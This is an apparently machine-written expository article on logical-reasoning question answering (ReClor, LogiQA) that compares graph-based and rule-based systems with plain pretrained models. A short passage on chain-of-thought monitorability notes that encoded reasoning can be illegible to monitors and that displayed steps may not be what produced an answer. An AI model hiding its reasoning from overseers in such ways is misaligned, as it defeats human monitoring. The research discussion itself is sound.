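# Explicit logical structure and implicit reasoning in question-answering language models

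## The task, the two kinds of model, and what inspectable means

Logical-reasoning question answering is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. A program receives a short passage, a question about it and a few candidate answers, and has to pick the answer that fits the argument in the passage. The text contains most of the facts the program needs, but the program has to draw a conclusion from them or spot an assumption or a flaw in the argument.

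Two kinds of system attempt the task. Systems that use *explicit reasoning* represent the units, relations or steps of the argument in a form separate from a neural network's hidden numbers, such as a diagram of linked clauses, a set of formulas or a written proof. Systems that use *implicit reasoning* get from the passage to the answer entirely within the hidden numbers of a pretrained language model, without showing the reader any steps. A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text and that developers then adapt or prompt for a particular job. Whether explicit systems are easier to inspect depends on what "inspect" means, because the word covers several properties that need not occur together.

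### One question, worked through

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text*, use an exam question about typing that makes a good running example. Its passage consists of two conditional statements. People with no keyboarding skills at all cannot use a computer. People who cannot use a computer cannot write their essays with a word processor. Given that both are true, the test-taker has to find the option that must be true as well:

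- A: Anyone who cannot write essays with a word processor has no keyboarding skills.
- B: Anyone who can write essays with a word processor has at least some keyboarding skills.
- C: Anyone who cannot write essays with a word processor cannot use a computer.
- D: Anyone with some keyboarding skills can write essays with a word processor.

The answer is B. Take a person who does write essays with a word processor. She can use a computer, because the passage rules out word-processed essays for anyone who cannot. And she has some keyboarding skill, because the passage rules out computer use for anyone who has none. (A program can make the same derivation with symbols and two rules of logic.)

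A good typist who uses a computer every day but has never learned to use a word processor is a counterexample to all the other options. The passage allows for such a person. He has keyboarding skills but cannot write essays with a word processor, so A and D are both false of him. He can also use a computer, so C is false too.

All four options use nearly the same words. They differ in which clause follows the "if" and where the "not" appears, so matching words between the passage and each option does very little to identify the correct one.

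### ReClor and LogiQA

The typing question comes from ReClor, a collection of 6,138 questions that Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) took from the admission tests for American law schools (the LSAT) and business schools (the GMAT). About 91% come from real exams and the rest from practice exams. Each question originally had five options, and the researchers deleted one wrong option at random. They set aside 1,000 questions for testing.

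Yu and colleagues sorted the test questions into 17 types. Only 4.6% are like the typing question, which asks what follows from a set of premises. Finding a flaw (11.7%), finding a necessary assumption (11.4%) and weakening an argument (11.3%) are each more than twice as common. One question asks why drivers who choose to keep their headlights on at all times have fewer collisions, yet laws that force everyone to do so do not reduce collisions. The right answer is that only very careful drivers use headlights when they don't have to, which no rule of logic can derive from the passage. The typing question therefore suits any system built around "if" and "not", but results on ReClor as a whole also depend on many questions that suit such systems less well.

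LogiQA is closer to pure deduction. To build it, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020, *LogiQA*) took 13,918 questions from China's national civil service examination, removed duplicates and questions that relied on pictures or tables, and kept 8,678. Five professional English speakers translated these, and three proofreaders sent back translations they found inadequate. A later version has 15,937 entries in Chinese and English (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*).

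Researchers still test reasoning models on ReClor, which supplies the correct letter for each question but no reasoning. The benchmark in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) therefore leaves its "explanation" field empty for every ReClor question. Answers are easy to mark, but nobody can grade a system's reasoning on ReClor by comparing it with a reference.

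### How a plain pretrained model answers

The standard method is simple, and most of the more elaborate systems build on it. The program joins the passage, the question and option A into one sequence, with a special marker at the front. The network turns the sequence into lists of numbers, and a final layer converts the list at the marker into a single score. The program does the same for B, C and D. With scores $s_1$ to $s_4$, the probability of option $i$ is

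$$P(o_i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{s_j}}$$

and the program picks the option with the highest. Training adjusts the network so that the correct option gets a higher probability. The network never processes two options together; they meet only in that fraction.

For the typing question, the whole output is four numbers. If B has the largest, the answer is right. But a reader cannot tell from the numbers whether the model used the sentence about keyboarding, the sentence about essays, both or neither, or even whether the passage made any difference.

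Exam writers leave accidental patterns in their options (in ReClor, right answers run slightly longer than wrong ones), and a network can learn them. To see how much these patterns help, Yu and colleagues trained five models on the options alone, without passage or question, four times each from different random starting points. They put any test question that some model got right all four times into an "easy" set. Random guessing would get about 0.4% of questions right four times in a row. The easy set contained 440 questions, and the remaining 560 formed the "hard" set.

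One of the two strongest models that the researchers tested on the full questions was RoBERTa-large, a widely used pretrained model of the time. Its accuracy in 2020, in percent, with different parts of the question hidden:

| | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, options only | 43.2 | 69.5 | 22.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, question and options | 45.8 | 72.0 | 25.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, passage, question and options | 55.6 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
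| Graduate students | 63.0 | 57.1 | 67.2 |

Part of the drop from 75.5% to 40.0% follows from how the researchers split the data, because they excluded from the hard set the questions that similar models could guess. The comparison within the hard set is more informative. Giving RoBERTa-large the passage and question raises its accuracy there from just under chance to 40%, so the model did get some information from the text. It got much less than the students did, though the human figures are rough because ten students answered only 100 questions between them.

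Results on LogiQA show more clearly what was missing. A smaller version of RoBERTa scored 35.3%, against 86% for three postgraduates. It scored 55% on questions about categories, which use words like "all" and "some", but 17% on questions that depend on "if" and 19% on those that depend on "only if", both worse than guessing. In one of these conditional questions, a dam downstream would stop salmon from swimming in a bay, and salmon are swimming there now. RoBERTa chose the option that there is a dam. Liu and colleagues attributed the mistake to the model dropping a "not".

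The typing question is made up almost entirely of "if" and "not", so it is easy to see why someone would add logical structure. Wang and colleagues argued that pretrained models work mainly with the meanings of words and hardly capture symbolic logic, so a system should identify the logical statements in the text and reason over them explicitly. The main motive was accuracy. That motive is weaker now, since *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that models from 2025 correctly answer 90 to 98% of an official LSAT's logical-reasoning questions. A person might also be able to inspect visible structure, which is a reason to add it even when the models are strong.

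### Legible, faithful, checkable

A system's reasoning is *inspectable* if it has three properties, each of which can hold without the other two. It is *legible* if a person can read and understand the steps. It is *faithful* if the steps shown are the ones that produced the answer. It is *checkable* if a person or a program can use the steps to find an error.

Legibility alone is the easiest property to achieve. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe systems in which a separate component, trained on written explanations, writes an explanation of the model's decision. Suppose a model picks D for the typing question, and such a component explains that the passage connects typing, computers and word processing, and that D expresses the connection best. Anyone can follow this explanation, but it has no known relation to the four scores and contains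 no claim definite enough to test.

A complete log of the arithmetic inside RoBERTa as it scores the four options would be faithful by construction, because those operations produced the answer, but nobody could read it. Rerunning the arithmetic would confirm that the computer multiplied correctly, but would not show that a "not" had been lost.

The case for checkability comes from Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps a person decide whether to accept an AI's answer only insofar as it lets the person verify that answer. If an AI highlights a path through a maze, a person can check the path by tracing it, without solving the maze or knowing how the AI found it. That path is also legible, but a checkable answer need not be. Fok and Weld compare the maze with the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two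 linked points share a colour. Finding a colouring can take an enormous search, but checking one takes a single pass over the links. With a million points, the list of colours would mean nothing to a human reader and would not record the search, yet a short program would catch any clash.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that earlier work defines legibility inconsistently. One definition they list, how well a weak verifier can reject bad answers, is closer to checkability. The narrower sense used above is close to that of Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Their legibility score measures only whether a human can read and follow the reasoning that a language model writes out before answering. Confused or mistaken reasoning can therefore get full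 marks, while encoded text can get none even if it contains every step that the answer needs.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Testing whether explanations help people doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the odd ones and make better decisions, even though the highlights misrepresented what the model had done. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and prefer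 to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from validity, which requires the steps to form a sound line of reasoning. Suppose a system actually infers from "no skills, no essays" that anyone with skills can write the essays, displays that inference, and answers D. Its steps are faithful but invalid, and a reader who knows the fallacy will spot it immediately. For someone looking for mistakes, a flawless derivation of B is worse if the model actually chose B because of a quirk in the option's wording. The derivation would reassure the reader about this answer without giving any warning about the next one.

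Checkability also depends on who is checking. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had language models analyse computer code for security holes, then gave each analysis to a jury of three other language models, along with the code and a reference answer. The jury judged whether the model was right about the existence, type and exploitability of a hole. On one model's 59 analyses, the jury's overall verdict matched the human verdict 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. Two human annotators with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, and much better than the jury agreed with either, so the steps were of some use to people but very little use to that jury.

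### Explicit and implicit as matters of degree

Nothing in the definition of explicit reasoning guarantees any of these properties. A survey, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gives a formal version that makes this easy to see. From an input $x$ a model $\pi$ first produces intermediate steps $z$, and then an answer $a$:

$$z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)$$

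The survey classes reasoning as explicit if the model outputs $z$ as text, and as implicit if $z$ stays inside the network. Under the broader definition at the start of this section, graphs and formulas also count as explicit. The formula allows the answer to depend on both $x$ and $z$ but doesn't require it to change when $z$ changes, so a model that produces $z$ but computes its answer from $x$ alone still fits the definition. The survey also describes explicit reasoning as directly observable and checkable. It is observable by definition, but the claim that it is checkable needs evidence for each system.

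Real systems don't fall neatly on one side, since most explicit ones contain a pretrained model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *From LSAT*, sort reasoning systems into symbolic, neural and mixed, and they count neural networks that operate on graphs as inferring implicitly, however clear the graph may look. Their own LSAT systems show how much the position of the network matters. In one, a network translates a puzzle's constraints into small programs, which the computer then executes by fixed rules. The network's reasoning is hidden, but a reader can check the translation it produces and follow every step after it. In another, for questions like the typing question, rules extract the logical statements and infer new ones, and a pretrained model then uses the result to score the options. A reader can see every statement the rules inferred, but not how the model reached the scores that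 decide the answer.

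## Splitting a passage into a graph of logical units

A logic graph represents the text of a question as a network. Its nodes are logical units, usually clauses, and its edges record how the units relate. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups wrote programs that build such graphs from ReClor and LogiQA questions and feed them into RoBERTa or a similar pretrained model. These programs include DAGN, Logiformer, FocalReasoner and the holistic graph network, which differ mainly in what they treat as units and relations. Each builds a separate graph for every answer option from the passage and that option, and, like the plain model, outputs four scores, one for each option.

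### Cutting the text into clauses

*DAGN* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a discourse-aware graph network that splits text at words such as "because" and "if". The researchers reasoned that these words separate the statements in an argument and hint at how they relate. Linguists call the words *discourse connectives* and the stretches of text between them *elementary discourse units*. DAGN cuts the passage and the answer option at common punctuation marks and at about a hundred connectives from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a million words of *Wall Street Journal* text in which annotators had marked such relations by hand. It leaves the question sentence whole because it rarely contains any of the argument.

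The typing question, with option B attached, gives six units:

1. you have no keyboarding skills at all
2. you will not be able to use a computer
3. you are not able to use a computer
4. you will not be able to write your essays using a word processing program
5. you are able to write your essays using a word processing program
6. you have at least some keyboarding skills

The first four units come from the passage and the last two from the option. Each connective or punctuation mark becomes an undirected edge between the units on either side of it. Edges have only two types, one for connectives and one for punctuation, so "because" and "although" produce the same kind of edge.

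The rule gives an odd result on this question. The "if" of the first sentence comes before unit 1, so only a comma separates units 1 and 2, and the conditional statement gets a punctuation edge. A full stop, an "and" and an "if" separate units 2 and 3. *Discourse-Aware Graph Networks for Textual Logical Reasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which describes an extended version of the same system, specifies that a connective takes precedence over punctuation in such cases. Units 2 and 3 therefore get a connective edge, although they make the same statement. Treating connective edges as the logical relations would misread both links.

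DAGN also builds a chain of the same shape for all four options, because each has the form "If …, …", so only the text inside the nodes distinguishes them. The 2022 version adds *variable edges*, which link a passage unit to an option unit when the two share a recurring phrase. Unit 4 now connects to unit 5 through "word processing program", and unit 1 to unit 6 through "keyboarding skills". These edges separate B from C and D. But option A mentions the same things in the same order as B, so A and B still have identical edges. They differ in their use of "not" and "no", which only the network's hidden vectors can capture.

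### Passing messages between units

Once the graph exists, DAGN uses it to change the numbers that RoBERTa has computed. For each token of its input (a word or part of a word), RoBERTa produces a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. Call the vector of the $l$-th token $\mathbf{t}_l$. The starting vector of unit $n$ is the sum over its tokens, where $S_n$ is the set of token positions in that unit:

$$\mathbf{v}_n = \sum_{l \in S_n} \mathbf{t}_l$$

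By then, RoBERTa has mixed information from the whole text into every token, so the vector for "you are not able to use a computer" already includes information from the rest of the text.

Next, the network gives each unit $i$ a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\alpha}\mathbf{v}_i + b^{\alpha})$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{\alpha}$ and $b^{\alpha}$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight sets how strongly the unit influences its neighbours. Each unit then collects a message from the units it has edges to:

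$$\mathbf{m}_i = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{W}_{r(i,j)}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

$\mathbf{m}_i$ is the message, $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of unit $i$, and $k_i$ is how many there are. $\mathbf{v}_j$ is a neighbour's vector and $\alpha_j$ its weight. $r(i,j)$ is the type of the edge between the two units, connective or punctuation, and $\mathbf{W}_{r(i,j)}$ is the learned matrix for that type. The message is thus an average of the neighbours' vectors, after the network has scaled each one and transformed it according to the edge. Finally the unit combines the message with its own vector:

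$$\mathbf{v}'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{u}\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{m}_i + \mathbf{b}^{u})$$

$\mathbf{W}^{u}$ and $\mathbf{b}^{u}$ are again learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit's value is a single number instead of a vector, and that units 1, 2 and 3 have the values 2, 1 and 4. Units 1 and 3 have weights 0.5 and 0.25. A punctuation edge multiplies by 1 and a connective edge by 2. Unit 2 has a punctuation edge to unit 1 and a connective edge to unit 3, so its message is ½ × (0.5 × 1 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 × 4) = 1.5. If $\mathbf{W}^{u}$ is 1 and $\mathbf{b}^{u}$ is 0, unit 2's new value is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

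Each round moves information along one edge. Huang and colleagues found that two rounds worked best on ReClor and three on LogiQA. In the 2021 graph for the typing question, unit 1 is three edges away from unit 4, so two rounds cannot carry "no keyboarding skills" to "not able to write your essays". The extended version lets the network learn shortcuts. It multiplies the tables of edges together, so that two units linked through a third become candidates for a direct edge, and keeps the candidates that score above a threshold.

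To score the option, DAGN adds each unit's updated vector back to the vectors of its tokens, $\mathbf{t}'_l = \mathbf{t}_l + \mathbf{v}'_n$. The graph's contribution to a token's new vector cannot be identified from that vector alone. A bidirectional network then processes the resulting sequence. DAGN condenses the passage into one vector and the question and option into another, joins both to RoBERTa's vector for the opening marker, and computes a score from the three.

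### Conditions, results and negation in a matrix

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Logiformer*, objected that DAGN's chain can separate closely related units. In their example, a ReClor passage starts and ends with Paula's visit to the dentist and in between discusses whether Bill and Damien will play golf, so the two sentences about the visit are at opposite ends of the chain. Logiformer therefore lets every unit exchange information with every other, and uses two graphs to favor exchanges between certain units.

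To build the *logical graph*, the program cuts the text into units at punctuation and at 100 common connectives. When a word such as "if", "unless" or "because" joins two units, the program labels one the condition and the other the result, and draws an arrow from condition to result. It stores the graph as a matrix $M$ with one row and one column per unit. An arrow from unit $p$ to unit $q$ puts a 1 in row $p$, column $q$. A unit that contains a word like "not" or "no" gets −1 in its diagonal entry.

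The four passage units of the typing question give:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two 1s represent the two conditional statements. All four units contain a negation, so every diagonal entry is −1. Unlike DAGN's edges, the 1s connect the units that each "if" relates.

The matrix enters the network through *attention*, the operation by which models like RoBERTa mix information. The network multiplies the unit vectors by three learned matrices to get tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, each with one row per unit. The product $QK^{\mathsf T}$ contains a score for every pair of units, and a high score in row $i$, column $j$ means that unit $i$ will draw heavily on unit $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a row, stops the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. Logiformer adds $M$ to the result:

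$$A' = \frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M, \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}(A')\,V$$

Softmax is the formula that turned option scores into probabilities in the previous section, here applied to each row.

Suppose the network's own scores are all zero. Without $M$, every unit would draw 25% of its new vector from each of the four units. With $M$, unit 1 draws 7% from itself, 53% from unit 2 and 20% from each of the other two. Unit 2 draws 11% from itself and about 30% from each of the others. The condition therefore draws heavily on its result, but the result draws no more on its condition than on the other two units. The −1 makes a negated unit draw less on itself but doesn't reverse its meaning. Since $M$ is a bias, a learned score of 3 or 4 in the wrong place would easily outweigh it.

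This matrix has no link between units 2 and 3, even though they make the same statement. A second graph links them. Xu and colleagues call it the *syntax graph*, although it records shared words. To build it, the program splits the text only at punctuation and removes very common words. It then counts the words that two pieces share, divides by the number of words in the shorter piece, and links the two if the result is above 0.5. Units 2 and 3 both contain "use a computer", so they score 1 and are linked. A second attention network uses this graph in the same way, and a learned gate then sets, for each token, how much of each network's output to add to RoBERTa's vectors.

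With an ordinary list of common words to remove, the rules give the following for the four options:

| Option | Diagonal entries for its two clauses | Passage units that its "if" clause overlaps | Passage units that its other clause overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C | −1, −1 | 4 | 2 and 3 |
| D | 0, 0 | 1 | 4 |

No two rows are the same, so the two graphs together distinguish the options, and a patient reader could find the answer from them. Only option B takes the two ends of the passage's chain, removes the "not" from both, and swaps their order. But Logiformer has no rule that makes this a valid inference. The network has to learn from thousands of exam questions that options with this pattern tend to be right.

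### Facts and key phrases as units

Clauses are poor units when the relation that matters is inside a clause. One LogiQA question states that Xiao Wang is taller than Xiao Li, Xiao Zhao is taller than Xiao Qian, Xiao Li is shorter than Xiao Sun, and Xiao Sun is shorter than Xiao Qian. It follows that Xiao Li is shorter than Xiao Zhao. A graph of clauses would have four nodes in a row, linked only by commas and an "and", with the height comparisons left inside the nodes.

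*Fact-driven Logical Reasoning* (Ouyang, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) uses smaller units for this reason. Its system, FocalReasoner, parses each sentence and extracts a subject, a predicate and an object, which together form a *fact unit*. All three become nodes, so "is shorter than" is a node between "Xiao Li" and "Xiao Sun", and edge types record the direction of the relation. A tool that detects when two expressions refer to the same thing then links the facts. One more node, connected to all the others, represents the question and option. Nodes exchange messages much as they do in DAGN. Training also penalises the system unless a subject's vector plus its predicate's vector is close to the object's vector.

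This works for the height puzzle but not for the typing question, whose facts would be something like "you, have, keyboarding skills", "you, use, computer" and "you, write, essays". None of these includes the "if", and Xu and colleagues criticise FocalReasoner for ignoring connectives. FocalReasoner does check whether the *question* is negative, as in "which of these weakens the argument?", and gives RoBERTa a special marker to indicate this.

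The holistic graph network keeps units of two sizes. Chen, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *Modeling Hierarchical Reasoning Chains by Linking Discourse Units and Key Phrases*, cut the text into clauses and also pick out a few key phrases, chosen by a standard formula that favours words prominent in this text but rare elsewhere. Two or three phrases per question worked best. Four kinds of edge connect the nodes:

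- from a clause to the next one in reading order
- between two clauses that contain the same key phrase
- between a clause and a key phrase in it
- between key phrases that come from the same word or have similar vectors

When a node collects messages, the network first weighs clauses against phrases as types, and then weighs the individual neighbours.

No type of edge in the graph represents the words "most", "some" and "every", although the inference in the main example depends on them. In that example, most lecturers who are effective teachers are eccentric, some non-eccentric lecturers are very effective teachers, and every effective teacher is a good communicator. It follows that some good communicators are eccentric. The graph treats "eccentric" and "non-eccentric" as forms of one key phrase and links the clauses that mention either.

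### What a reader can see

In every case the researchers can print the units and the edges, and all of them go on to print numbers from inside the network:

| System | Units | Edges | Numbers displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGN, 2022 version | clauses | connective, punctuation, shared phrase, learned shortcut | a weight for each unit |
| Logiformer | clauses; pieces between punctuation marks | condition to result; word overlap | attention between units, for both graphs |
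| FocalReasoner | subject, predicate, object | roles within a fact; same referent | attention between nodes |
| Holistic graph network | clauses and key phrases | reading order, shared phrase, mention, similarity | attention between nodes |

Xu and colleagues make the boldest claim, writing that Logiformer's logical structures and attention maps provide "excellent interpretability for the logical reasoning process" and that its units and relations are "consistent with the human cognition". Their case study shows 11 units with four condition–result pairs, and attention maps in which darker squares mean stronger connections. Ouyang and colleagues try to interpret FocalReasoner's reasoning from its attention weights. In their example, a node about students who rank in the top or bottom 30% "attends strongly" to one about playing improving performance, and they take this to show how the model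 found the option that weakens the argument. Chen and colleagues describe the relations in their graph as "bridges in the reasoning process". Huang and colleagues say DAGN models logical reasoning explicitly, but note that it is still unclear what kind of logical structure helps.

The weights that Huang and colleagues print for DAGN take some interpreting. One of their example passages argues that family businesses can pay relatives very little, which keeps costs down and profits up, so a family business is a family's surest way to prosper. The question asks for the flaw in this argument. With the correct option attached, the passage's conclusion gets the lowest weight, 0.005, and a unit containing only the word "Hence" gets the highest, 0.46. Huang and colleagues call that unit significant because it indicates an entailment, but a reader can learn very little from the weights about how the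 system used the conclusion.

All of these case studies also use questions that the full system answered correctly, so they don't show what the graph or the map looks like when the answer is wrong. Only experiments can determine whether either one explains the answer at all.

### Where the extraction breaks

The unit containing only "Hence" is a splitting error. "Hence" is on DAGN's list of connectives, so it should have become an edge. The program apparently matches only lower-case words, and this "Hence" is capitalized because it starts a sentence. If so, the "And" in the middle of the typing passage would also become a unit.

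The opposite mistake, splitting text that should stay together, is also common because many connectives have other uses. In one option for the family-business question, the program splits "willing to work for low wages" in two, evidently at "for", and "doing so promotes the family's prosperity" at "so". In a passage about diet, "frozen", "fruit" and "vegetables" become three units. None of them can be true or false, so none can be a premise or a conclusion. A trained segmentation program may not do better. Huang and colleagues wrote their own rules because SegBot, one such program, did not work well on exam texts like ReClor's. Chen and colleagues nevertheless used SegBot to split the same exam questions for the holistic graph network.

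A harder problem is that writers often leave the connective out. "The bridge is closed. The bus will be late" gives a cause and its effect, while "The bridge is closed. The tunnel is open" draws a contrast, but only a full stop separates the sentences in each pair. *DiscoTrack* (2025), a multilingual test of how well language models follow a text, defines such relations as implicit, meaning that the reader has to infer them. The Treebank's annotators inferred them by hand and supplied the missing connective. DAGN gives both pairs the same punctuation edge, and Logiformer's logical graph gives them no arrow. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a study of what language models infer from connectives, cites evidence that pretrained models reason better about relations between clauses when the connective is present. The graphs are therefore least informative when the connective is missing, which is also when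 models most need help.

Word matching fails in a similar way. In Logiformer's case study, one sentence contains "he gets married" and another "his wedding". The two phrases share no content words, so the program doesn't link them, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. The holistic graph network could link them because it connects key phrases with similar vectors, but only if it selects both as key phrases. Its similarity edges are meant to capture antonyms as well as synonyms, but they don't show which of the two a given pair is.

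The program can get a relation wrong even when the connective is explicit. The golf passage has the units "Bill will not go golfing" and "Damien agrees to go golfing too", joined by "unless". That means Bill stays home if Damien doesn't agree. Xu and colleagues write the relation as $U_4 \rightarrow \neg U_3$, where $U_4$ is Damien's agreement and $U_3$ is the unit "Bill will not go golfing". If $\neg$ reverses the unit, the formula means that Bill goes whenever Damien agrees, which the passage never claims. If $\neg$ only flags the "not" already in the unit, the formula means that Bill stays home when Damien agrees, which is even further from the passage's meaning. A reader can quickly catch this error by checking the formula against the sentence, but RoBERTa would have produced no formula to check if it had made the same error internally.

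Catching an error in the graph corrects only one edge. None of the four systems combines two statements into a third that the reader could check. *AdaLoGN* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) keeps the graph and the message passing but also infers further logical relations and adds them to the graph.

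## Deriving unstated conclusions with rules of logic

A passage can imply a statement that appears in none of its sentences, as the typing passage implies option B. LReasoner, AdaLoGN and PathReasoner use rules of logic to derive such statements, but they still rely on a pretrained model to choose the answer. LReasoner adds the derived statements to the text as sentences, AdaLoGN adds them to a graph as edges, and PathReasoner uses them to write extra training questions.

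### Contraposition and transitivity

LReasoner is the system that Wang and colleagues built around the typing question. It first replaces phrases with symbols. A parser, a program that finds the grammatical parts of a sentence, picks out the phrases, and phrases that overlap by more than 60% get the same symbol. If a negative word such as "no" or "unable" occurs in a phrase or just before it, the program puts ¬ ("not") in front of the symbol. If a keyword such as "if" or "since" connects two phrases, it draws an arrow from the condition to the result. The typing passage gives three symbols:

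- α: have keyboarding skills
- β: be able to use a computer
- γ: be able to write essays with a word processor

and two statements:

$$\neg\alpha \rightarrow \neg\beta, \qquad \neg\beta \rightarrow \neg\gamma$$

LReasoner then applies two rules until they produce nothing new. *Contraposition* swaps the two sides of an arrow and negates both:

$$(p \rightarrow q) \Rightarrow (\neg q \rightarrow \neg p)$$

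If q is false, p must be false too, because a true p would have made q true. *Transitivity* joins two arrows that share a middle term:

$$(p \rightarrow q) \wedge (q \rightarrow r) \Rightarrow (p \rightarrow r)$$

For the typing passage, the derivation runs as follows, with double negatives cancelled:

1. Contraposition turns ¬α → ¬β into β → α. Anyone who can use a computer has keyboarding skills.
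2. Contraposition turns ¬β → ¬γ into γ → β. Anyone who can write the essays can use a computer.
3. Transitivity joins γ → β and β → α into γ → α. Anyone who can write the essays has keyboarding skills.
4. Transitivity also joins the two original statements into ¬α → ¬γ. Anyone without keyboarding skills cannot write the essays.

Step 3 is option B. Option A is ¬γ → ¬α, C is ¬γ → ¬β and D is α → γ. Each of these three reverses an arrow that the passage states or implies, and neither rule allows that without also negating both sides. A reader can check this without knowing about neural networks, and a program could answer the question by finding the option that appears in the list of derived statements.

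### Turning the formulas back into sentences

LReasoner turns the derived statements into English and gives them to a pretrained model along with the passage, the question and an option, rather than looking up the answer. In *From LSAT*, Wang and colleagues explain that such hybrids are useful because hand-written rules are readable but inflexible, and work poorly on noisy text, which neural networks handle better.

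For each option, the program selects the derived statements that share a symbol with it, counting α and ¬α as different symbols. It puts each statement into an "If …, then …" template and appends the resulting sentences to the input after a special marker. The model then scores the option as usual.

In Wang and colleagues' diagram for the typing question, options B and D receive the same three sentences, for β → α, γ → β and γ → α. Options A and C both receive the sentence for ¬α → ¬γ. The added text therefore doesn't distinguish B from D, and the model has to detect that one of the sentences repeats B and reverses D. For ReClor, the implementation adds at most two derived statements per option, so it would have to omit one of the three in the diagram. If it omitted γ → α, the model would have to derive it from the other two.

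The model compares these sentences with the option internally, so LReasoner could derive γ → α correctly, display it, and still choose D.

### Training on passages with altered logic

Wang and colleagues also train the model to react to small changes in logic. The program picks one of the statements it has extracted from a training passage and deletes it, reverses it or negates one of its symbols. It then writes the altered statements out as a new passage. The typing passage could change in these ways:

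| Operation | Effect on the statements | Does B still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | ¬β → ¬γ disappears | No |
| Reverse | ¬α → ¬β becomes ¬β → ¬α | No |
| Negate | ¬α → ¬β becomes ¬α → β | No |

The altered passage uses nearly the same words as the original but no longer supports the right answer. Let $s^{+}$ be the model's score for the right answer with the original passage and $s^{-}$ its score for the same answer with the altered one. Training adds a penalty:

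$$L_C = -\log\frac{e^{s^{+}}}{e^{s^{+}} + e^{s^{-}}}$$

The penalty is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.31 if the original passage scores one point higher. Researchers call this approach *contrastive learning* because the model learns from the contrast between two similar inputs.

The method assumes that every alteration breaks the argument, but some don't. If the typing passage had a third conditional about printers, deleting it would leave B just as certain, but the penalty would still push the two scores apart. The contrastive training improved accuracy more than the derived sentences did, but it only changes the network's weights, which leaves nothing for a reader to inspect. A later method, *LFC-DA* (2025), makes the contrast more systematic by expanding a few formulas by rule into correct and erroneous variants and having a language model write both out as training text.

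### Adding inferences to a graph

Like DAGN, AdaLoGN builds a graph from the passage and an option. No rule of logic applies to DAGN's connective and punctuation edges, so Li and colleagues label each edge in AdaLoGN with one of six relations: "and", "or", "implies", "is implied by", "is the negation of", and "unknown". "Is implied by" is the reverse of "implies", and "unknown" links neighbouring units when the program finds no other relation between them.

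The labels come from Graphene, an existing tool that splits sentences and identifies the rhetorical relation between the parts. AdaLoGN uses a fixed table to convert each relation into a logical one. A list or contrast becomes "and", a result becomes "implies", and a condition, cause, purpose or background becomes "is implied by". If Graphene labels "while the band was playing" as background to "the mayor arrived", the graph will record that the band's playing implies the mayor's arrival.

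Three rules then propose new edges between units $u_i$, $u_j$ and $u_k$:

- *Hypothetical syllogism*: if $u_i$ implies $u_j$ and $u_j$ implies $u_k$, then $u_i$ implies $u_k$. This is transitivity under its traditional name.
- *Transposition*: if $u_i$ implies $u_j$, then not-$u_j$ implies not-$u_i$. This is contraposition. If the graph has no unit for a negated statement, AdaLoGN creates one.
- *Adjacency-transmission*: if $u_i$ has an "and", "or" or "implies" edge to $u_j$, and $u_k$ stands next to $u_i$ in the text with an unknown relation to it, then $u_k$ gets the same edge to $u_j$.

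The last rule is a guess about how people write and is not logically valid. For example, from "The museum is free on Sundays. If it rains, the match is off", it can infer that the match is off if the museum is free on Sundays. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule "may generate false propositions". They keep it because it can fill gaps in Graphene's output, such as when the tool links only the last two items of a list of three.

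An example adapted from LogiQA shows what the valid rules can and can't derive. A company can put product B on the market on schedule if and only if its funds turn over normally. If they don't, the development of product C can't stay on schedule. Product C is on schedule. Transposition gives "if C is on schedule, the funds turn over normally", and the syllogism extends this to "if C is on schedule, B is on schedule". The right option is that B is on schedule and the funds turn over normally. Reaching it requires combining the new conditionals with the fact that C is on schedule, a step known as *modus ponens*. AdaLoGN and LReasoner have no rule for this step, so the neural network has to handle it.

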